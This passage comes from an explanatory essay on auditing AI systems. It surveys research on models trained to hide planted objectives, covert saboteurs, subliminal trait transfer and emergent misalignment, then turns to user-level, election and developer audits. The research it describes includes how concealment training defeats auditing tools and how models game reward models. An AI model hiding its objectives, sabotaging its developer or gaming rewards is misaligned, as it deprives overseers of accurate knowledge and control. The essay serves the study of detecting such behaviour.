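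The last thing to examine is the reward model. *SAFER* (2025) identifies 32 safety-related features inside a reward model and uses them to score the preference pairs the model was trained on. The scores could help an auditor find doubtful labels, or help an attacker choose which labels to flip. But a reward model usually starts as a pre-trained language model and gets some of its values from it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and those built on Google's Gemma models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models using the same source and amount of preference data. So an auditor could approve every rating in a dataset and still not know what the reward model will favour.

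### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever reward models score highly, whether or not users would want it. To test auditors, they asked four teams of researchers to find this secret objective.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's training. The model was first trained on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate or to answers that end by recommending a film. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught it to exploit most of these biases. Finally, it learned to conceal this objective. Concealment was consistent with one of the invented biases, that reward models give an extremely low score to any answer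 admitting that training on human feedback might have gone wrong.

Three of the four teams found the objective. Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data won 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and the rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings. The interpretability tools and the data search mattered most for winning. For example, an agent that notices chocolate in an odd place can search the training data for chocolate and find a document that explains it.

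That result supports data audits, but the search was easier than usual because someone had written documents that spelled out the model's motive. No document told OpenAI's models to mention goblins. They learned to do so from rewards, and an auditor looking for an objective learned in the same way would have only the scores and the rewarded answers to examine. Anthropic also cautions that it used this game both to develop the agents and to test them.

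The replication shows how hard an audit can be without the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B in a similar way, and it exploited five biases that its training documents described but that it had never been trained to exploit. After the concealment training, automated questioning almost never got it to admit anything, even when the questioner already knew what it was hiding. Two prompts that had occasionally worked on the original model failed on this one. Asking the original model to write the user's next message had revealed something in 1.2% of attempts, and asking it to continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour had done so in 11.4%. A feature inside the new model's network looked more promising, because it was active both where the model exploited a bias and where the training documents described one. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing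 game with it, so they do not know whether it would have led anyone to the answer.

Results from one model are weak evidence for comparing methods, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour was right. None of the tools gave it the training data. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. With the best tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied openings for the audited model to continue, it succeeded 58.0% of the time.

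How the model acquired its behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent won 51.3% of the time against models that learned from documents about the behaviour and had the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. It won only 22.2% of the time against models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger kind. An auditor who finds nothing wrong therefore can't tell how much that means without knowing how the developer trained the model.

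Sheshadri and colleagues describe a case in which the agent succeeded by recovering some of the training data from the model. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this in ordinary chat. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations contained many such users. The agent then succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. An auditor with access to the training conversations could have read them directly instead of recovering them from the model.

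Other tests from 2026 also do without the training data. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, so the task was easier than the ones above. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses the speed of learning as evidence. The auditor trains a small fraction of the model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour and measures how quickly the model picks it up, since a model that already has the behaviour has less to learn. The test is reliable only if this fraction is the right size. The auditor also needs a suspected behaviour to test for, and training records are a good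 place to find one.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

A data audit works only if the auditor can recognise dangerous examples. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues cast doubt on auditors' ability to do this with a phenomenon they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every response that contains anything except numbers and separators, then train a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student is more likely to name the cat than it was before this training.

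Cloud and colleagues found this between copies of the same model but not between models that had started from different random weights, and their theory explains why starting weights should matter. Here is a simplified version. Let the student have weights *w*, and let the teacher have *w* + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the output for some input changes when the weights change. Then the two models' outputs differ by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one step of gradient descent, of size η, to reduce the squared difference, it moves by

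```
step = η · Jᵀ J Δ

and so   Δ · step = η · |JΔ|² ≥ 0
```

The result is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's trait and usually moves somewhat towards it. The argument doesn't require the input to mention cats, but it does require both models to share *w* and therefore *J*. If the student has different weights, the same lists of numbers push it in some other direction, and the guarantee no longer holds.

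Transfer can happen without this guarantee, so auditors can't ignore data written by unrelated models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) studied Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models, and found some transfer in every combination tested, including between the two families. Transfer was usually much weaker without the guarantee. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than any student in the control group, and their median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points, though one student in that group gained 61.1 points.

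*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that the transfer is weaker because part of the internal direction that represents a trait is specific to each model. It also found that some preferences, such as those for raccoons and giraffes, did not transfer even to the same model.

Tang and colleagues also tried an increasingly common method in which the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. With this method, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The researchers had removed text that mentioned the animal, but the teacher's probabilities for animal words still reached the student. Most of the effect disappeared when they excluded those words from the calculation. An auditor who read only the text would have missed the teacher's probabilities.

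The student's history matters as much as the teacher's. Tang and colleagues trained students from 13 checkpoints of a Pythia model on numbers from teachers built on the same 13 checkpoints, and repeated this for other models and traits. The strength of transfer was close to a simple product:

```
transfer ≈ (strength of the teacher) × (receptiveness of the student)
```

With a correction for how close together the checkpoints were, this explained 95% to 98% of the variation. Some checkpoints were good teachers but poor students. The same file of numbers could therefore be almost harmless to one version of a model but harmful to a later one, so an auditor who calls the file safe has to specify for which model.

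How the student is trained and how people use it afterwards may matter too. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned one of Alibaba's Qwen models on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's usual system prompt. In their strongest result with that prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the prompt was present and 12.9% when it was absent, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small addition to them. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the effect does not always depend on LoRA. An auditor still needs to know the training method, since it can determine whether a trait appears in a particular model.

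Researchers have looked for ways to inspect such data directly, with limited success. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared a model's internal responses to 512 subliminal examples and 512 ordinary lists of numbers. It found a signal, clearer in Gemma than in Llama, but the researchers said they would probably not have recognised it without already knowing the trait. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that auditors could detect traits tied to particular words only in the finished model, not before training. None of the study's audits of the finished model detected a behaviour carried deeper in the network. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites newer work that can pick out the subliminal part of an otherwise harmless dataset, so detection may improve.

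For now, the record of where the data came from is more useful than the data's content, because an auditor who knows which model wrote the numbers can test that model for unwanted traits. Testing the model may not be enough, though. Tang and colleagues built teachers that had about the same preference but passed on different amounts of it, depending on whether the documents that taught them the preference stated it at the beginning or at the end. An auditor may therefore also have to examine a teacher's training data to know what the teacher will pass on.

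### Narrow data with broad effects

Emergent misalignment differs from subliminal learning in that an auditor can see the problem in the data but wouldn't guess its consequences. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes, without being asked to and without warning the user. On subjects unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. An auditor who read the training data would have predicted insecure code but not these other failures.

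Betley and colleagues also made a second version of the dataset, in which the assistant's answers were the same but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request explains the answer without implying that the assistant means harm. An auditor who scanned only the answers for security holes would have reached the same verdict on both datasets.

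Training data with no harmful content can also cause emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports it in models trained to express unpopular tastes in art and music, and few auditors would think to flag such data.

Later work shows that the stated purpose hides the effect more than it removes it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the educational version and again found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. But when they worded the questions like the training requests, with a line about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. With the same wording, models trained on secure code stayed near zero, and GPT-4o trained on the same educational data gave 0.3% misaligned answers. Since the educational data were identical, the difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o must come from the models or from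 how OpenAI's service fine-tunes them.

Examining a model before fine-tuning may give some warning of misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted how misaligned a model's answers to test questions would be after narrow training from its internal responses to the same questions beforehand. Nobody yet knows why misalignment spreads so far beyond the narrow training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the competing explanations rest on different combinations of models and data, so researchers can't test them against each other. The kind of harm also depends on the data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful things.

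Emergent misalignment makes it hard to judge data without the model, but it is also one of the best reasons for auditors to ask for the data. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which is closer to how bad examples would enter a real training set. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. With a system prompt requiring answers formatted as Python strings, the rate was 22.3%. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Few auditors would think to test a general-purpose chatbot with questions about fishing trips unless they had seen the recipes.

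More training on good examples reduces emergent misalignment but does not eliminate it. After GPT-4o had trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, its rate with the Python prompt fell to 0.41%, compared with zero for the original model. Developers can also add a system prompt during training that accounts for the bad behaviour, so that the model does not learn it as its normal character. *Inoculation Prompting* found that training with the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and then leaving it out in use substantially reduced emergent misalignment.

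But this remedy can create triggers that are hard to foresee even after reading the data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset containing 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, and added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every example. Without a system prompt, most of the models almost never gave their name as Hitler, even when a question used the format of the 90 examples. When the training instruction was restored, they did so nearly every time. An auditor who had read the data would have thought to try that instruction, but the models also often called themselves Hitler when the system prompt told them never to adopt any unexpected characters.

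## The case for auditing the deployed system together with its users

An auditor can test a model thoroughly, read its training data and still miss harm that depends on who uses the system and what they do with its answers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the example of phishing in *AI safety is not a model property*. A phishing email may warn an employee about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model that wrote the email has no access to it. A developer could therefore reliably stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. The best defences, such as software that scans messages and blocks known malicious links, work outside the model.

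In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that asking whether an AI system is safe only makes sense in a specified context. Their claim is narrower than the title, since it mainly concerns misuse and they make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, holds that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's own view.

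One of their examples holds up less well now. In 2024 they played down the help that models could give bioterrorists, arguing that the information was already online and the laboratory work was the hard part. Anthropic now treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help with known weapons. But Anthropic also allows vetted users looser filters, which fits the essay's main argument, because the danger of a biology question depends partly on who is asking.

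Advocates of this approach would audit the product, its users and the institution that acts on its output as a single system.

### What people do with a good answer

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument excludes harm from people relying too much on a model's flawed medical or legal advice. In those cases, they wrote, it makes sense to study the model. An experiment in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) suggests that studying the model is not enough even there.

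For a study by Bean and colleagues, three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups each had a chatbot running on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

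When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

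The transcripts show why people didn't get the full benefit of the models' knowledge. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, often because the person had left something out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. People then failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and people's final answers were hardly better, with 38.7% of the conditions correct. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

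Cheaper tests without human participants would not have revealed this. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. They also used a model to simulate the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on particular scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

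Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026. Newer models may ask better questions and explain more clearly. Bean and colleagues expect them to do better on medical benchmarks but do not know whether users will do better too. The participants were also only acting ill, and someone with a real headache might try harder. These limitations are reasons to repeat the experiment with current models, since no one could have predicted its result from the exam scores.

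Professionals can also fail to benefit from AI help. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and did worse either way than the AI alone. A hospital that has a doctor check an accurate model's output therefore can't assume that the two together will be at least as accurate as the model alone.

### Changing what users see

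Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, list the interaction between people and AI among six targets for audits after release, but they see no good benchmarks for it and no clear place to start. Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) had already proposed a starting point in *Sociotechnical Audits*. Their sociotechnical audit combines an algorithm audit, which varies a system's inputs and observes its outputs, with a user audit, which varies what the system shows people and observes how they respond.

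They tried the method on targeted advertising, which rests on the assumption that people respond better to ads chosen for them. The audit took two weeks:

1. Participants installed a browser extension, which spent the first week recording the ads they received and whether they viewed or clicked them.
2. In a survey, participants rated how much the ads interested them and how well the ads represented them. The survey included ads that had gone to another participant, their randomly chosen partner.
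3. For the second week, the extension replaced each person's ads with ads from their partner's collection.
4. Participants then took a second survey with the same kinds of questions.

Of the 402 people who set up the extension, 244 finished. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, their average interest in the ads they saw fell from 3.89 to 2.74 after the swap, and their feeling of being represented fell from 4.10 to 2.77. So targeting does work, although people rated even their own ads only about neutral. The drop also seemed larger for women, non-binary people and people who were not white. An auditor who examined only the algorithm and recommended ending all targeting might not have known that these groups could lose the most.

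Lam and colleagues also report that people got used to ads targeted at their partners. After a week of seeing them, participants' interest in these ads had risen by 16.9% on average, while interest in their own had fallen by 1.6%. They suggest that much of the apparent success of targeting comes from familiarity, which would weaken the case for collecting so much personal data. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that targeting works. In their main statistical analysis, the difference between the two weeks was significant only for whether people recognised an ad, and the rise in interest appeared in follow-up comparisons. No group kept its own ads for both weeks, so the study could not directly check how ratings would have changed without the swap. But the extension worked only on computers, and participants almost certainly kept seeing their own ads on their phones, which Lam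 and colleagues think made the effect look smaller than it was.

The method also has ethical limits. Researchers can swap shoe advertisements, but they can't give judges different risk scores to see how many defendants go to jail. Researchers who rearrange social media feeds use much the same design as Lam and colleagues, but the stakes are higher than in advertising.

### From the first dataset to the last decision

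In Computer Weekly's *Scrutinising AI requires holistic, end-to-end system audits*, Gemma Galdon Clavell, founder of the auditing firm Eticas, describes a socio-technical audit as one that runs from the choice of training data to the moment when a person handles the decision.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools is her main example of an audit that stops too soon. It requires independent auditors to compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. Suppose an employer accepts 50 of 100 male applicants and one of two female applicants. The ratio of the two rates is

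```
(1 / 2) ÷ (50 / 100) = 1
```

which is a perfect score, and nobody has to ask why only two women applied. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, compare three datasets instead: the data that trained the model, the data from its live use, and reference data on the population, for example from a national statistics office. They imagine a company with such a bad reputation among women that only very strong female candidates apply. The company takes care to accept men and women at equal rates. A model trained on its records learns to demand more from women, yet the selection rates look fair. The comparison with the population reveals that women are missing from the data. It can't reveal why, and an auditor would still have to find out whether the cause was the company's reputation or, say, a shortage of women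 in the profession.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues define the data from live use as a record of what the model decided, rather than what the recruiter did next. They recognise the problem with this, since a recruiter may overrule the model, and an auditor who never sees the final decisions can't tell whom the company hired. Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, told a conference covered by Computer Weekly that most of the risk the firm finds is in places where people interact with an algorithm. Auditors therefore need to ask the people who use the output how they interpret it. Public agencies often can't inspect the systems they buy because suppliers refuse access, citing intellectual property. After one such refusal over a welfare system, the government of New South Wales in Australia began to require access in its tenders.

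AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, would also include people who never use the system. Marsh, in *Why we need to audit algorithms and AI from end to end*, begins with workers in Kenya who labelled violent and sexual material for $1.30 to $2 an hour so that chatbots could learn to avoid it. At the other end are women whose faces appear in fake sexual images. The two harms are connected because better labels can protect the women, but producing them hurts the workers. An auditor who looked only at the product and its users would miss the workers. This is a strong argument for breadth, but Marsh offers an agenda rather than a method. No single audit could cover energy use, wages, training, interfaces and every later misuse. Marsh proposes dividing the work, which assumes that somebody can combine the findings and account for faults that pass from one supplier to the next.

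### Seven chatbots and the midterm elections

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the testers took common questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in a third of its answers, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. In Spanish, 32% of the voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared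 with 14% of the same questions in English.

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported the results for the broadcaster NPR, and the companies replied. According to a summary of the story, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic objected that the testers had done part of their work through its API, the interface for outside developers, where some of Claude's safeguards might have been inactive. This objection concerns which system gave the answers, not whether they were wrong. The testers replied that they had compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar.

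If the comparison was sound, it refutes the objection. But the comparison was internal, and outsiders would need its error rates and dates to judge it, especially because Anthropic had recently changed the standing instructions on its website to improve how Claude responds to requests for voting advice.

Meta had made a similar objection two years earlier. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) tested five models, including Meta's Llama 2, on election questions. Meta's spokesperson told Proof News, the outlet behind *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, that using APIs made the analysis "meaningless" because the public would use a different product, Meta AI. When Meta put the same questions to Meta AI, the product mostly referred people to official sources.

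Both the companies and the testers had a point. A voter needs to know how the chatbot on the website behaves, while a newspaper that builds a voting guide on the API needs to know how the API behaves. A finding about one carries over to the other only if someone has compared them. This dispute is easier to settle than the one over COMPAS, a tool that predicts for American courts whether defendants will reoffend. As Vadlamani and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's errors fell more heavily on Black defendants, and the developer replied that its scores were calibrated across racial groups. ProPublica and the developer were applying different standards of fairness, so further testing could not have settled the matter. For Claude, an auditor could ask the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and publish the two error rates.

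NPR also ran its own test, in which reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but four produced lists of candidates when the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked again. OpenAI objected that the reporters had set out to get a particular response and that most people do not use ChatGPT this way. An auditor of the whole system has to decide which users to include, and impatient users are surely common enough to be among them.

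How many people such errors harm is a further question. Roughly,

```
people misled = people who ask × share who get a wrong answer × share who act on it
```

The testers measured the second factor, and the developer holds the data on the first. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations, in which about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. These shares are small, but the total number of conversations is very large. The third factor can't be measured from chatbot answers alone. It would require an experiment with people, like the one on medical advice, and the voting test included no voters.

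### What Digital Services Act audits examine

The European Union already requires yearly audits of some deployed systems. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay an independent auditor to check whether they comply with the Act. The auditors read policies, interview staff, test internal controls and examine samples of decisions, then reach a conclusion on each duty. These duties include explaining moderation decisions to users, offering a feed that is not based on profiling and keeping a public archive of advertisements. The overall opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is either of the last two, the company has a month to say how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations. The company must later publish the report.

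One of these duties covers the product and its users together, because it requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks created by both their design and their use, including risks to elections, children and mental health. The auditor must check whether the company has done this properly, but the Act does not require the auditor to run an experiment on users. A platform could therefore in principle receive a positive opinion even if no outsider had measured its effect on anyone.

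Outside researchers can do some of this measuring. The Act forbids platforms to show children advertisements based on profiling, and a researcher can test this with accounts that differ in age and interests. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok, argues that such tests can independently check the official audit reports. It also concedes that the tests are often hard to reproduce and that their results may not stay valid for long. The Act also lets approved researchers request internal data from platforms, which could help them learn more than test accounts reveal.

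### Cause, cost and delay

Critics object that this kind of audit can show harm without showing its cause. That is true of a survey or a collection of complaints. Users who noticed ChatGPT's goblins, for example, could not have traced them to a reward signal. Experiments can show more about causes. Lam and colleagues ran the ad swaps themselves, so they have good evidence that targeting raised people's interest, although they can't say which data about a person made the difference. Bean and colleagues could locate the failure because they had also tested the models alone. Otherwise, they would have known only that people using chatbots did badly, and the obvious conclusion, that the models lacked medical knowledge, would have been wrong. An audit of the whole system therefore works best when it includes a test of the model alone.

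Accountability does not always require knowing the cause of an error. If a chatbot gives a voter the wrong registration deadline, the company is responsible whether the error came from old training data or a failed web search. The company must find the cause to fix the error, but it has the records to do so.

The objection about cost is partly right. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) reports that testing advertising platforms from outside takes substantial money, effort and time. It suggests that platforms could give auditors special access under rules that protect the auditors' independence. Paying participants can be cheap, however. Bean and colleagues paid 1,298 people £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total. Lam and colleagues paid $30 to each person who finished, about $7,300 in total. Skilled staff and software presumably cost more, but auditors can reuse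 some of the software.

Delay is harder to avoid. Bean and colleagues collected their data in under eight weeks, but the paper appeared almost 16 months later. An auditor would not have to wait for journal publication, but some effects on people take time to develop, and Lam and colleagues recommend studies of four weeks or longer. For some risks, such as a model helping people make a pathogen, any wait for evidence from use is too long because an outbreak could happen first.

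Galdon Clavell and colleagues compare audits to clinical trials, in which a drug has to work in the laboratory before anyone tries it on patients, and each phase then tests it on more patients. Bean and colleagues recommend a similar progression, from invented scenarios to more realistic conditions. The comparison fails in one respect, because a drug stays the same throughout its trial, while a company may change its chatbot several times before a four-week study ends. Auditors need the developer's cooperation to keep the product fixed for that long, or even to learn exactly when it changed.

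## The case for auditing the developer

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. An auditor who spent those two months on Fable 5.1 would have finished just as customers were moving to Fable 5.2. But an audit of how Anthropic trains, tests and releases its models would have applied to both, and probably to the next model too.

Advocates of auditing the developer also point out that only the developer holds all the parts of the system. No outsider had all the records that OpenAI used to trace the goblins, and only Anthropic could say what day it edited the instructions for Claude Code.

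Some important systems never reach customers. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic covers an unreleased model, called Model 2, alongside Mythos 5, and argues that a misaligned model is more likely to cause a catastrophe through use within the company than through outside use. An audit of Anthropic's products would have missed Model 2. Developers have begun to let outsiders study the risks of internal use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. The assessment drew on non-public information and the companies' best internal models.

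### Abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues warn against abstraction errors, or judging the whole by one part, because they think risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices. Even if a model refuses every dangerous request in testing, testers can't tell from its answers whether a thief could copy its weights from the company's servers and train the refusals away. They also can't tell whether managers could overrule the safety team shortly before a launch and release the next model without the same tests.

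Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would check whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The law and industry best practice matter because a company can write policies that are easy to meet.

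This is a lot of work for one audit. Brundage and colleagues accept that one audit may examine only one area, as long as auditors together cover everything. But readers of a narrow audit then need to know what it left out, or they may make the same abstraction error that the auditor avoided.

An older scheme, proposed in *Auditing large language models* (2023) by Mökander, Schuett, Kirk and Floridi, divides auditing into three layers. A governance audit examines the company that designs and distributes a language model, including its procedures for managing risk. A model audit examines the model after initial training and before release. An application audit examines a product built on the model, and has to continue after release because the product's behaviour and effects can change. Each audit should inform the others. For example, if a model audit finds that a model handles medical questions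 badly, the auditor of a health app built on it knows what to test first.

Mökander and colleagues treat the company as one of three layers to audit, and an auditor could in principle complete the governance audit without running the model. Brundage and colleagues would examine the model as part of the audit of the company, so that the auditor can check whether the test results justify the company's decisions. The second design seems better for a company like Anthropic, whose argument about risk depends on its models' abilities, its training methods and its monitoring together. However, Mökander and colleagues' older scheme also covers products that other firms build on the model, which an audit of the developer mostly leaves out.

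### How much an audit can establish

Two audits of the same company can justify very different amounts of confidence, depending on how much the auditors had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to make the difference visible:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | largely information from the company | mainly the properties of a particular system | best current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
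| AAL-2 | more non-public information and fewer of the company's statements | risks at the level of the company, assessed more broadly | near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | fewer assumptions | risks across the company's relevant systems and processes | not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | fewest assumptions | that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | not yet feasible |

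At AAL-1, for example, an auditor might establish that a model passed a set of tests but take the company's word that customers get the same model. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that the company had not swapped the model, hidden a second one or withheld bad results. Nobody can yet do this for a large AI developer. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and the companies themselves to pay for research into how it could be done.

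Under the proposal, an auditor states the assumptions behind each finding, and even a well-supported finding lapses automatically when a key assumption fails. If an auditor concluded that a company's monitoring was adequate for a certain model, the release of a much more capable one would trigger a new review. Software would watch for quick changes, such as edits to a system's configuration, while people would periodically review things that change more slowly, such as governance and safety culture.

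Advocates of auditing the developer can cite this, since it implies that findings about governance last longer than findings about a model. But governance findings may not last long either. Anthropic lists several changes to its safety policy since its previous risk report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. It also changed how it reviews the risk reports. An organisation keeps its name and many of its staff, but the rules an auditor has checked can change almost as fast as the models. One response is to have the auditor approve planned changes in advance.

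### Auditors inside the companies

Outside reviewers had some access to Anthropic before 2026. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other internal material, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. As an outside reviewer, however, METR could ask only about things it had some reason to suspect.

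In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. The following month Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had begun receiving employee-like access. The company says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

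According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the METR team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can redact information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

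A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Two of the assessors have described what they will examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six of its staff will work at OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with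 OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the developer wanted.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access and that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the partners credible and their investigations valuable, but agrees that the programme does not keep Altman's promise.

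The difference affects what these audits can show about OpenAI. If Transluce finds that the company's tests miss a kind of deception, it has found a weakness in the tests, but it would need other access to find out whether managers knew about that weakness when they released a model. An evaluator with broad access can pursue that question from one department to another, while one with a fixed scope may have to stop. Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will at least know which parts of the company it could not examine.

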